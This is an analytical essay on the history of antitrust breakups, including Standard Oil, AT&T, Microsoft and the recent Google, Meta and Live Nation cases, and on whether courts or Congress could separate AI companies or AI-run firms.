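In 1999 Mobil merged with Exxon, the former Standard of New Jersey. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed the deal after the companies agreed to sell more than 2,400 gas stations and a refinery. BP, a British company, had already bought the successors based in Ohio and Indiana. These deals did not rebuild the old monopoly, because the oil market was now global and had many other large producers. In 2004 the FTC said its merger control had helped prevent further concentration in the industry. Still, a breakup lasts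 only as long as someone is willing to block the mergers that would undo it, and Exxon and Mobil, the two largest eastern successors, reunited 88 years after Standard Oil was broken up.

### Whether the breakup or the automobile did more

Critics of the breakup point out that Standard was losing ground before the Court ruled. New oil fields had opened in Texas and California, where Standard's pipelines gave it less control, and competitors such as Gulf and Texaco had grown there. The figures below do not all measure the same thing, but they show a clear decline in Standard's position.

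| Year | Share held by Standard companies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 86.5 percent of refined products | Thompson |
| 1911 | under 70 percent of refining | Cato Institute |
| 1915 | over 60 percent of gasoline production | Thompson |
| 1926 | about 45 percent of refined products | Federal Trade Commission |

By these figures, the group's share fell by more than 2.3 percentage points a year in the seven years before the breakup and by less than 1.7 a year in the fifteen years after it. If the breakup had been the main cause of the decline, one would expect the share to have fallen faster afterward.

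The industry was also growing. Gasoline production rose from 5.8 million barrels in 1905 to 300 million in 1926 as Americans bought cars, and total crude oil production grew more than fivefold in about the same time. No company could easily have kept control of a market growing that fast. The FTC credited both the breakup and this growth with reviving competition, but did not say which mattered more.

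Regulation of the pipelines also contributed. In 1906 Congress required interstate oil pipelines to carry other companies' oil at reasonable rates, but Standard either ignored the law or accepted only huge shipments, in some cases at least 300,000 barrels. The breakup didn't solve this problem, because successor companies still owned the pipelines. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission imposed a conduct remedy, cutting the minimum shipment on certain routes from 100,000 barrels to 10,000. Further voluntary cuts followed, and independent refiners began to use the pipelines extensively.

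Part of the case for the breakup is that a single large company might have held back a useful technology. Around 1909 William Burton, a chemist at Standard of Indiana, began developing thermal cracking, which used high heat to get more than twice as much gasoline from a barrel of oil. Headquarters called his plan to build it at full scale foolhardy, and Standard of Indiana went ahead only once it was independent. The other successors later copied the process. The Cato Institute tells this story even though it thinks the Court decided the case wrongly. The benefit arrived within a few years, while the successors still had the same owners, because one group of managers could no longer stop another from trying something.

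In *Rewriting History*, Comanor and Scherer (1995) sought a broader test by comparing oil refining with steel from 1899 to 1939. They chose these industries because the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil but refused to break up U.S. Steel. They examined market shares, productivity, plant sizes, profit margins and exports. At first the two industries performed similarly. By the 1930s competition had intensified in oil, and the Standard companies' combined share had stopped falling. U.S. Steel kept prices high enough to shelter its competitors and steadily lost market share to them, and the whole steel industry was badly prepared when imports arrived in the 1960s. Comanor and Scherer conclude that the breakup did little harm in the short run and considerable good in the long run.

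This is the best evidence that the breakup worked, but it compares only two industries, and they differed in other ways. New oil fields brought in competitors that Standard had not already bought, and nothing similar happened in steel. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the breakup from that of the new oil fields.

New oil fields and the automobile probably did most to end Standard's control of the industry. The breakup mattered more for the part that its successors kept. In 1927 five successors together refined nearly 42 percent of the country's crude oil, an average of a little over 8 percent each. Without the breakup, one company would probably have had that entire share, along with the money to buy many of its new competitors.

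The successors became rivals because shareholders sold their stakes and managers wanted their own companies to grow. The successors to an AI-run firm might not compete, even under different owners. If the same AI model went on managing all of them, they might keep making the same decisions without any agreement that a court could forbid. A breakup decree might therefore have to require the new companies to use different models as well as have different owners.

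## What did the breakup of AT&T change?

On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a federal antitrust suit. The breakup separated the local networks, which were still monopolies, from long-distance calling and telephone equipment, where competition had become possible. The new local companies had to stay out of those markets until Congress replaced the court's restrictions in 1996. Standard Oil's successors were in the same business and barely competed for about ten years. AT&T and its former subsidiaries, by contrast, became one another's customers and suppliers, with opposing interests from the start. AT&T's competitors gained customers, and patenting increased. The local companies later merged with one another, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T.

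### The 1956 decree

AT&T and its subsidiaries were known as the Bell System. Western Electric made the equipment, Bell Laboratories did the research, Long Lines carried long-distance calls, and local operating companies connected homes and offices. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make AT&T give up Western Electric, alleging that the two companies had monopolized telephone equipment.

AT&T asked the Defense Department for help. Judge Harold Greene's opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982) draws on a congressional investigation of what followed. According to AT&T's own record of a meeting in 1953, the attorney general told the company's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case." The secretary of defense then sent the attorney general a letter, drafted by AT&T, saying that losing Western Electric would damage vital defense projects.

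The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as a binding order and can later modify. AT&T kept Western Electric but could operate only in regulated communications, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell System used. AT&T also had to license its patents to anyone who applied. Licenses for existing patents were free, but it could charge reasonable royalties for later ones.

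The restriction on AT&T's business lasted 26 years. It kept the company out of the computer industry, which its managers had not considered much of a sacrifice in 1956, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. But it did not keep AT&T small. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) calculates that AT&T's revenue in 1974 equaled 1.7 percent of US GDP, compared with 1.3 percent for Apple in 2020. A law that confined an AI-run firm to one industry would let it grow as large as that industry allowed.

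### What the free patents achieved

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied whether the free licenses helped other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so the researchers counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared these counts with citations to closely matched patents that belonged to other companies and were not affected by the decree.

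*How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that citations to Bell's patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations, in the first five years. It roughly estimates the value of the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

The lasting gains were all outside telecommunications, because the decree gave AT&T's competitors the technology but not access to customers. A company that used Bell's transistor patents to make hearing aids could sell them to anyone. One that used Bell's patents to make telephone switches had to sell mainly to AT&T's local companies, which bought from Western Electric.

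### Why the government sued again

In the late 1960s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, began to let other companies compete with AT&T. It allowed customers to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, and let a small company called MCI link offices in St. Louis and Chicago. In 1977 an appeals court ruled that MCI could sell ordinary long-distance service too.

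But almost every long-distance call started and ended on local lines, and AT&T controlled more than 85 percent of local service. Its local companies could charge MCI more for a connection than they charged Long Lines. AT&T also made customers attach a protective device to other companies' telephones, and competitors complained that it was slow to supply the device. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again, accusing AT&T of using its local monopoly to exclude competitors from long distance and equipment.

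AT&T replied that its monopoly kept basic service affordable. It charged more than cost for long-distance and business calls and used the profits to hold down prices for households and rural customers. AT&T predicted that competitors would enter only the overpriced markets and that local rates would then have to rise. It was right, but whether it had broken the law was a separate question.

William Baxter, who took charge of the case in 1981, thought the problem was combining a regulated monopoly with businesses that faced competition. Suppose regulators let a local telephone company owned by AT&T charge its customers enough to cover its costs plus a fair profit. The company pays Western Electric, AT&T's equipment maker, $120 for equipment that a competitor sells for $100. Telephone customers pay the extra $20 through their rates, AT&T keeps it as Western Electric's profit, and the cheaper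 competitor loses the sale. An independent local company would gain nothing by overpaying.

Economists disagree about how strong this incentive was, since regulators were supposed to catch such practices. Anne Bingaman, who later held Baxter's job, argued in *Testimony before the Telecommunications Subcommittee of the House Commerce Committee* (1995) that AT&T had found new ways to obstruct competitors faster than courts and agencies could stop the old ones. The fight over whether customers could use their own equipment lasted from the 1940s until the breakup.

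An AI developer that sold models and also owned AI-run firms could favor its own firms over their competitors, for example by giving them newer models. But a competitor could switch to another developer as long as several sold comparable models, whereas MCI had no other local network to switch to. The argument for separation would be much stronger if one developer's models became as hard to replace as the local telephone lines were.

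### What the 1982 decree divided

The trial began in January 1981 before Judge Greene. Several members of President Reagan's cabinet wanted to drop the case, and the Defense Department again warned that a breakup would harm national security, but Baxter refused to give in. In September, after the government finished presenting its evidence, Greene declined to dismiss the case and wrote that the evidence showed repeated violations over a long period.

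AT&T's executives now expected to lose the antitrust case. They most wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Labs and to escape the 1956 ban on selling computers. The local telephone companies were less profitable, especially without money from long distance. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give them up in return for keeping the rest and being allowed to enter new businesses. Most newspapers reported the deal as a victory for AT&T.

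The two sides tried to avoid a full review by describing the settlement as a change to the 1956 decree. Greene called this reasoning "disingenuous" and asked for public comments, receiving more than 600. He approved the settlement in August after making changes, most of which helped the local companies.

AT&T combined its 22 local companies into seven regional ones, known as the Baby Bells. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) required AT&T to give them the equipment, staff and technical information they needed to run local service independently of AT&T. They took over any shared facility they used more than AT&T did. Until September 1987, they could call on Bell Labs and Western Electric for support. Judge Harold Greene let them keep the Bell name and the profitable Yellow Pages directories, and he let them sell telephones but not make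 them.

The decree barred the Baby Bells from long distance, information services, equipment manufacturing and almost any other business that was not a regulated natural monopoly. They also had to give every long-distance company connections equal in type, quality and price to those they gave AT&T, a requirement known as equal access. AT&T could not buy back any of the Baby Bells.

As in the Standard Oil breakup, shareholders received stock in every successor in proportion to what they already owned. This did less harm at AT&T, which had millions of small shareholders and nobody like Rockefeller to control all the companies. After the breakup, AT&T's managers wanted to sell equipment at a high price, while the Baby Bells' managers wanted to buy it cheaply.

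The breakup did not bring competition to local calls. Each Baby Bell was still a monopoly in its own region, and most states still banned competition for local service in 1995.

### How one judge supervised the industry

Greene supervised the decree until 1996. A Baby Bell could enter a forbidden business if it showed "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition there. The companies began applying almost immediately. In July 1984, Greene announced that the Justice Department would have to review each request before he considered it, and asked the department to respond within 30 days.

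Senator Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican, described the results to the Senate in June 1995, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record.

| Year | Requests the department finished | Average age of those still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 23 | just under 2 months |
| 1988 | not given | over 1 year |
| 1993 | 7 | 3 years |
| 1994 | 10 | 2½ years |

The backlog grew even though the companies filed fewer requests after 1991. That year they agreed to combine many of their requests into a few general ones, and the department promised to act on these quickly. One of these combined 23 requests to offer long distance and other services to wireless customers, and the department took three years to pass it to the court. AT&T, which could apply to Greene directly, got a decision in seven months on its purchase of McCaw, the largest cellular company. Baby Bells partly owned some of McCaw's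 networks, so Greene had to waive parts of the decree, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Waives a Key Barrier in AT&T's Bid to Buy McCaw* (1994).

Pressler counted 266 waiver applications. Greene had approved 249 in full and 5 in part, denied 6, and not yet ruled on the other 6. Pressler wanted to keep the Justice Department out of the new telecommunications law, so he had a reason to stress delay. He also told the Senate that the wireless request was still pending, although Greene had granted it in April. But Bingaman, who was arguing for the department, also put the total at more than 250 waivers.

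In *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment* (1995), Rubin and Dezhbakhsh concluded that the delays cost far more than the reviews could plausibly have been worth, even if every decision was correct. The reviews may have been more useful than the approval rate suggests, because companies had little reason to make requests they expected Greene to refuse.

Greene did refuse the most important request, made by several parties in 1987, to remove all the restrictions on the Baby Bells' business. He wrote in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1987) that control of local service had given the Bell System its power over competitors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*, the next year he let the Baby Bells transmit information services but insisted that strict controls remain because the companies were still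 behaving anticompetitively. The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the restrictions were still necessary, but Pressler said it later refused to carry out these reviews.

The decree covered companies that a Baby Bell owned or that were linked to it by "substantial common ownership." The common-ownership test became important when Pacific Telesis, the Baby Bell in California and Nevada, spun off its wireless business as AirTouch. AirTouch asked Greene to declare it free of the restrictions, according to RCR Wireless News' *Greene Readies to Rule Whether AirTouch Must Follow Bell Rules*. A spun-off company usually starts with the same shareholders as its former parent, so an aggregation rule for AI-run firms would have to define when the two stop counting as one.

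Pressler estimated that the department had about 50 people working on telecommunications. They fell behind on waiver requests from only seven companies, which together filed 20 to 30 in a busy year. A waiver system for AI-run firms could face many more companies, and AI systems could write the applications at almost no cost.

### How Congress replaced the decree

By 1995 both parties in Congress wanted to take telephone policy away from the courts, but they disagreed about how to decide when a Baby Bell could enter long distance. Under Pressler's bill, the FCC would verify that the company had completed a 14-step checklist for opening its local network to competitors. Bingaman thought a company could complete every step and still keep competitors out, for example by charging too much to connect their calls. She wanted the Justice Department to check first whether competition had developed.

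The Telecommunications Act of 1996 followed Pressler's approach. It required local telephone companies to let competitors connect to their networks and lease parts of them. A Baby Bell could sell long-distance service outside its region immediately, but within its region only after the FCC found that the company had met a 14-point checklist. The FCC had to give weight to the Justice Department's opinion but could overrule it. Greene then ended the decree, as Tech Monitor reported.

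The act turned the ban on long distance into an incentive, because a company that opened its local network could enter a large new market. The Wells Fargo freeze similarly ended once the firm met a regulator's conditions. Bell Atlantic received the first approval, for New York, in December 1999, almost four years after the act. By the end of 2003, the Baby Bells had permission throughout their regions.

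### How the Bell companies came back together

The 1996 act also made it easier for the companies to merge. A speaker at a later US Senate hearing said that since 1995 the number of telecommunications mergers submitted for government approval had risen by almost 50 percent and their combined value eightfold, and attributed this partly to the act. Within 25 years of the breakup, six of the seven Baby Bells belonged to two companies.

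| Baby Bell | What happened | Company today |
|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell (SBC) | Bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name | AT&T |
| Pacific Telesis | Merged into SBC | AT&T |
| Ameritech | Merged into SBC | AT&T |
| BellSouth | Merged into the new AT&T in 2006 | AT&T |
| Bell Atlantic | Merged with NYNEX, then bought GTE and became Verizon in 2000 | Verizon |
| NYNEX | Merged with Bell Atlantic | Verizon |
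| US West | Became part of another telephone company | Lumen |

The decree had forbidden AT&T to buy a Baby Bell. When SBC agreed to buy AT&T for $16 billion, nine years after the decree ended, only ordinary merger law restricted the deal. Two weeks later Verizon agreed to buy MCI, the company that had done most to open the long-distance market. The US Department of Justice investigated both deals for more than eight months. It objected to overlapping private lines into hundreds of commercial buildings, but allowed the mergers under settlements.

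Unlike the old AT&T, the new company had no monopoly on equipment, and it competed with Verizon, cable companies and wireless networks. In 2011 the Justice Department sued to stop it from buying T-Mobile, another wireless company, and AT&T abandoned the deal. But AT&T once again owned both local networks and a national long-distance business, the combination that the government had spent years taking apart. The competition that the structural separation was meant to encourage had given Congress a reason to end the separation.

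### Prices and productivity

Defending her department's case, Bingaman told Congress that residential long-distance rates had fallen by more than 50 percent since the breakup, and that more than 25 million residential customers had changed long-distance companies in 1994. Part of the drop in rates came from shifting costs to local service, which long-distance customers had been subsidizing. Local rates rose, and customers reported being less satisfied with their service, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

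Whether a household gained depended on how much it spent on long-distance calls. Suppose long-distance prices halved and the monthly charge for local service rose from $10 to $16. A household that had spent $20 a month on long distance would save $4 overall, while one that had spent $4 would pay $4 more.

Factories that made telephone equipment became more productive as a group. Using data on individual plants, Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation. They separated two possible causes. An industry's productivity can rise because its plants improve, or because the better plants take over more of the production. With two plants, the calculation is

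industry productivity = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂,

where p is a plant's productivity and s is its share of output. If the plants have productivities of 1 and 2 and produce half the output each, the industry's productivity is 1.5. If the better plant's share rises to three quarters, the figure becomes 1.75, even though neither plant has improved.

The industry's productivity gains came mainly from companies shrinking unproductive plants, or often closing them, while productive plants grew. *The dynamics of productivity in the telecommunications equipment industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1992), an earlier version of the paper, reported no increase in the average plant's rate of productivity growth. The closures fit the idea that guaranteed orders from the local companies had kept some of Western Electric's weaker plants open.

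The breakup does not explain all of the change, because the government had been gradually deregulating the industry since the late 1960s (Earle 2016). But Western Electric's share of the local companies' purchases fell quickly, from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

### Whether the breakup hurt innovation

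Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested this by looking at patents. They compared 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents from 1965 to 1974 with 6,144 related fields in which it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed nearly the same trend through the 1970s, then began to diverge around the time AT&T agreed to the breakup.

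From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 31 percent, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The central estimate is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors. The increase came from companies outside the Bell System, about half of it from companies that already held patents in similar technologies. Inventors also spread their work over a wider range of approaches. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a comparable increase of about 15 percent in oil technologies after the breakup of Standard Oil.

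By one estimate, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than Bell would have without a breakup, a drop of 24 percent. The estimate compares them with a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's earlier record. IBM made up almost half of this average. The government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If this encouraged IBM to patent more, the comparison would exaggerate Bell's decline.

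Bell's successors filed more highly cited patents after the breakup, about 16 more a year than expected, an increase of 37 percent over Bell's earlier average. Watzinger and Schnitzer think competition made AT&T more willing to replace its own products. A Bell Labs engineer had developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because it thought people would make fewer calls if they feared being recorded.

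Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies may patent more just to protect themselves from new competitors. But research spending by other telecommunications companies also rose after the settlement, from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent. The study's data end in 1990, so they don't cover Bell Labs after 1996, when AT&T spun off most of it with the former Western Electric. The government had failed to take this equipment business from AT&T in 1956, but AT&T chose to give it up, partly because other telephone companies did not want to buy from a competitor.

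### How much was due to divestiture

The breakup took effect alongside equal access and rapid technological change. The legal scholar Glen Robinson argues that the transformation of telecommunications began long before the breakup and did not depend on it. The FCC approved MCI's first route, which used microwave radio instead of a cable between cities, five years before the government sued AT&T.

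New technology alone does not easily explain the increase in patents. A general electronics boom would have increased patents in the comparison fields too. Because a boom limited to telecommunications might not have done so, Watzinger and Schnitzer repeated the analysis without patents for software and data transmission, the fields where new rules and technologies were most likely to distort the result. They still found an increase of 16 percent.

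In the equipment market, divestiture probably mattered more than the rules on access. The FCC had already made the protective devices unnecessary in 1979 by introducing a system for approving other companies' telephones. After divestiture in 1984, the largest buyers of switches and cables no longer belonged to the largest seller.

Equal access probably did more than divestiture itself to help long-distance competitors win customers. MCI's early customers had to dial an access code before each call, and MCI had to accept worse terms than Long Lines, AT&T's own long-distance division. After the breakup, customers could choose MCI as their regular carrier and dial normally. Equal access was a conduct remedy, so regulators could in principle have imposed it without breaking up AT&T, but AT&T's local companies would still have profited from giving MCI poor connections. Divestiture removed that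 motive, which made equal access easier to enforce.

The 1956 decree is the closest thing to a test of what happens without divestiture. It opened Bell's patents to competitors but left AT&T in control of the local companies. It produced no lasting increase in telecommunications innovation, whereas the 1984 breakup did. This comparison is evidence for divestiture, but it doesn't prove that divestiture was the main cause of the increase, because technology changed greatly in the 28 years between the decree and the breakup.

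## Could courts or legislators break up or separate AI companies now?

No American court has broken up a major company for monopolization since AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984. Between September 2025 and September 2026, judges refused to split Google in two separate cases and ruled for Meta in a third. An AI company would probably avoid a breakup too, because courts now want proof that a company's illegal conduct created or preserved its power before they order one. Congress can separate businesses by statute without such proof, as it did with banking in 1933, and two of its members want it to do so with AI. Their proposals would restrict what AI developers may own, but neither would limit how much an AI-run firm may hold.

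### What the Microsoft appeal requires

In the 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 1998, arguing that Microsoft had protected this monopoly by holding back the Netscape browser and the Java programming language, which could have let the same software run on any operating system. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, tried to monopolize browsers, and tied its own browser to Windows. In June 2000 he ordered the company to split into two, one for Windows and one for its other software.

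A year later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the breakup. It upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but reversed the finding on browsers and sent the tying claim back for reconsideration. The judges criticized Jackson for ordering a breakup without hearing evidence about remedies or adequately explaining his choice. They also removed him from the case because he had secretly given interviews to reporters about it.

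The court then set a higher standard of proof for a breakup than for a violation. To prove a violation, the government only had to show that Microsoft's conduct was reasonably capable of helping it keep its monopoly. Netscape and Java were young products that might have failed anyway, and the judges did not want a monopolist to escape liability because nobody could know whether such products would have succeeded. A breakup required clearer proof of a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and Microsoft's market power. If Microsoft would have dominated without breaking the law, a breakup would take away a position it had earned, and an order to stop the illegal conduct should be enough.

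Breaking up Microsoft also posed a practical problem. Standard Oil and AT&T were groups of subsidiaries, many with their own managers and equipment. The Cato Institute, which welcomed the ruling, notes that the court called Microsoft a "unitary" company, one that had not grown through mergers and would be harder to divide. The Justice Department dropped its request for a breakup in September 2001 and settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct. When the D.C. Circuit upheld those rules in 2004, Chief Judge Ginsburg repeated the court's instruction that the remedy be "tailored to fit the wrong."

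Suppose an AI-run firm wins most of a market over ten years by charging low prices and reinvesting its profits, and then pays its last competitor to leave. The payment is probably illegal, and a court could forbid more like it. But the court would be unlikely to break up the firm, because the firm already had its power when it paid. If a single AI system made all the firm's decisions, it would also be hard to decide where to divide the firm.

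### Why Google kept Chrome

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their products. That November, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and possibly its Android operating system, stop the payments, share data with competitors, and avoid investing in AI products that answer queries. The department dropped its proposed ban on AI investments the following March.

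On September 2, 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome or Android, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google had broken the law through its contracts with other companies, and it had not used Chrome or Android to impose them. Eleven former antitrust officials from both parties had urged him to order a sale only if the asset had a significant causal connection to Google's monopoly and selling it was proven to be reasonable and necessary. Hughes Hubbard, the law firm of William Kolasky, one of the eleven, says Mehta applied this framework and found a Chrome sale "a poor fit for this case."

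Instead of breaking up Google, Judge Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors. Google can still pay to be the default search engine. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025), which the Stanford legal scholar Douglas Melamed helped write, concludes that Mehta was right not to order a breakup but criticizes part of his order on the default contracts.

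Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the D.C. Circuit to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without a ban on the payments, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, has told the court that Chrome should have an independent owner (MediaPost, *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for oral arguments as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

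### Why Google kept its advertising exchange

The government had a stronger argument for divestiture in its second case against Google, over online advertising, because the products it wanted Google to sell were themselves the monopolies. Chrome had only been a route to Google's search monopoly. Website publishers use one of the advertising products, DFP, to manage their advertising space and the other, AdX, to auction it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for both and tied the two products together. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both.

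Brinkema refused to break up Google's ad tech business on September 2, 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), a commentary that favors a breakup, describes the judge's reasons. Brinkema thought a split would be too complex, and that making Google's products work with competitors' products would achieve the same result. She agreed with Google that courts do not order divestiture for illegal tying. She also faulted the government for not having a buyer, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business.

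The plaintiffs had warned that whenever Google gave up one way of favoring itself, it invented another. Brinkema answered that courts do not break up a company just to make sure it has no motive to break the law again. William Baxter reasoned the opposite way in the AT&T case, where he wanted the breakup in order to remove that motive.

Google must now let publishers use DFP without AdX and connect both products to Prebid, an open-source system for auctioning advertisements. Its tool for advertisers may not steer their bids toward Google's own exchange. A monitor and a technical committee will supervise compliance for six years, rather than the fifteen the plaintiffs requested. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory but said it was still considering its options. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* mentions that Google was appealing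 by late October. By contrast, the European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025 for similar conduct, holds that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

AI helped Google in both cases. Mehta thought chatbots might challenge its hold on search. Brinkema thought AI might threaten the growth of advertising on websites, though she acknowledged that it was less developed there than in search. Montoya objects that AI has so far strengthened Google's position in search.

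An AI developer could use this argument more easily, because the leading developers have changed places so often. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates of what businesses spend to build products on other companies' models. OpenAI's share of this spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40 percent. Given these figures, a judge would hesitate to treat either company's position as a lasting monopoly.

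### Meta and Live Nation

ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank that opposes such breakups, predicted after the Chrome ruling that Mehta's standard would make a breakup unlikely in both the advertising case and the Meta case, even if the government won on the law. The prediction was right about the advertising case, and the Meta case never reached the remedy stage.

The FTC sued to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta had a monopoly. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg concluded that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube, since people spent much of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching videos from strangers. Almost five years after suing, the FTC had to show that Meta still had a monopoly at the time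 of the ruling. A case against an AI developer could easily take as long, and the developer's market would probably change even more in that time.

The FTC appealed in January 2026, and Meta still owns Instagram and WhatsApp. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the government's record in trying to break up large technology companies at 0-3, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

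Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, is in more danger of being broken up. The two merged in 2010, so there is an obvious way to divide them. The government allowed the merger on condition that the company not punish venues for using other ticket sellers, and in 2019 the Justice Department concluded that it had repeatedly violated that condition. The department and a large group of states sued in 2024.

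In March 2026 the Justice Department settled with Live Nation mid-trial and let it keep Ticketmaster. ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) reports that the terms include a $280 million fund, a 15 percent cap on fees at Live Nation's amphitheaters, a four-year limit on exclusive deals with venues, and access for competitors to Ticketmaster's systems. AEG, a competing promoter, estimates that Ticketmaster would still control about 6,500 of the 7,500 annual events at major venues.

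After the Justice Department settled with Live Nation, the states continued the case and won a jury verdict. Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports that the department defends its settlement as a faster way to help artists and venues than anything the states could win. In July, Live Nation asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the states had not proved economic harm to venues (Houghton, *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*, 2026). As of the end of November, the states' request for a breakup was due to go to trial in 2027 (Houghton, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, 2026). If the states win, it will be the first major breakup since AT&T's, though it will split a company that was created by a merger.

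### Whether courts are right to be reluctant

In a 2001 article, *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, the economist Robert Crandall reviewed the major court-ordered breakups and found little evidence that they had increased output or lowered prices. He accepted that competition grew after the breakup of AT&T, but he thought that equal access, the rule that gave all long-distance companies the same connections, could have produced it without the cost of a breakup.

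The fate of American Tobacco fits his argument. The Supreme Court ordered its breakup two weeks after Standard Oil's. In 1946 the Court upheld the convictions of the three largest cigarette companies, all formerly part of the trust, for conspiring to monopolize the market again. *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries* (2001) draws a similar lesson from Baxter's career, that the government can prove a company broke the law without knowing how to fix the market.

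One reply is that some breakups failed because of their design. The Standard Oil decree left the same shareholders in control of every successor company, and competition grew as those shareholders sold their shares. Crandall also wrote two decades before Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting rose after the breakup of AT&T, a benefit that would not show up in a study of prices. With equal access alone, AT&T would still have had a motive to give competitors bad connections.

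Crandall's critique is more convincing for companies like Microsoft, with no existing dividing line for a court to follow, than for companies like AT&T and Live Nation, whose businesses already operate separately. Most current proposals for AI would separate businesses that already operate separately, and they would come from Congress, which does not have to prove monopoly, misconduct or causation.

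### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants to separate AI companies from all other business. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. These include receipts from AI data centers, chips and other equipment for them, advanced robotics, and AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold every year as training methods improve.

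The $200 million threshold is low. Ramzanali and Rajan put the market for access to AI models at $37 billion in 2025, so a company could reach the threshold with about half a percent of that market. An aggregation rule would stop a developer from dividing its receipts among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold.

Under section 4, a company above the threshold must meet five conditions.

1. It conducts no business outside AI.
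2. It does not own shares in, lend to or otherwise finance any business outside AI.
3. No entity engaged in a business outside AI holds it.
4. It shares no officers or directors with any entity that is not itself a covered AI company.
5. It takes part in no joint ventures with such an entity.

The FTC would enforce these conditions. Existing companies would have 90 days to comply after the bill became law, and others would have 90 days after they crossed the threshold. AT&T had almost two years to complete its breakup after agreeing to it. Section 4 allows no waivers or extensions. That would prevent a backlog like the one Judge Greene faced, but the FTC also couldn't give more time to a company that was trying to comply.

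A separate part of the bill would make each covered company issue the government enough new shares to own 50 percent of the company.

The bill would require Google to separate its AI business from YouTube and the rest of the company, and someone would have to decide whether a search engine that answers questions with an AI model counts as an AI business. Microsoft and Amazon could not keep their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Read literally, the third condition could exclude ordinary investment funds as owners, because investing is a business outside AI.

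But the bill would not separate the parts of the AI industry, so one company could still design chips, run data centers, develop models and build robots. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Separating the layers of the AI industry

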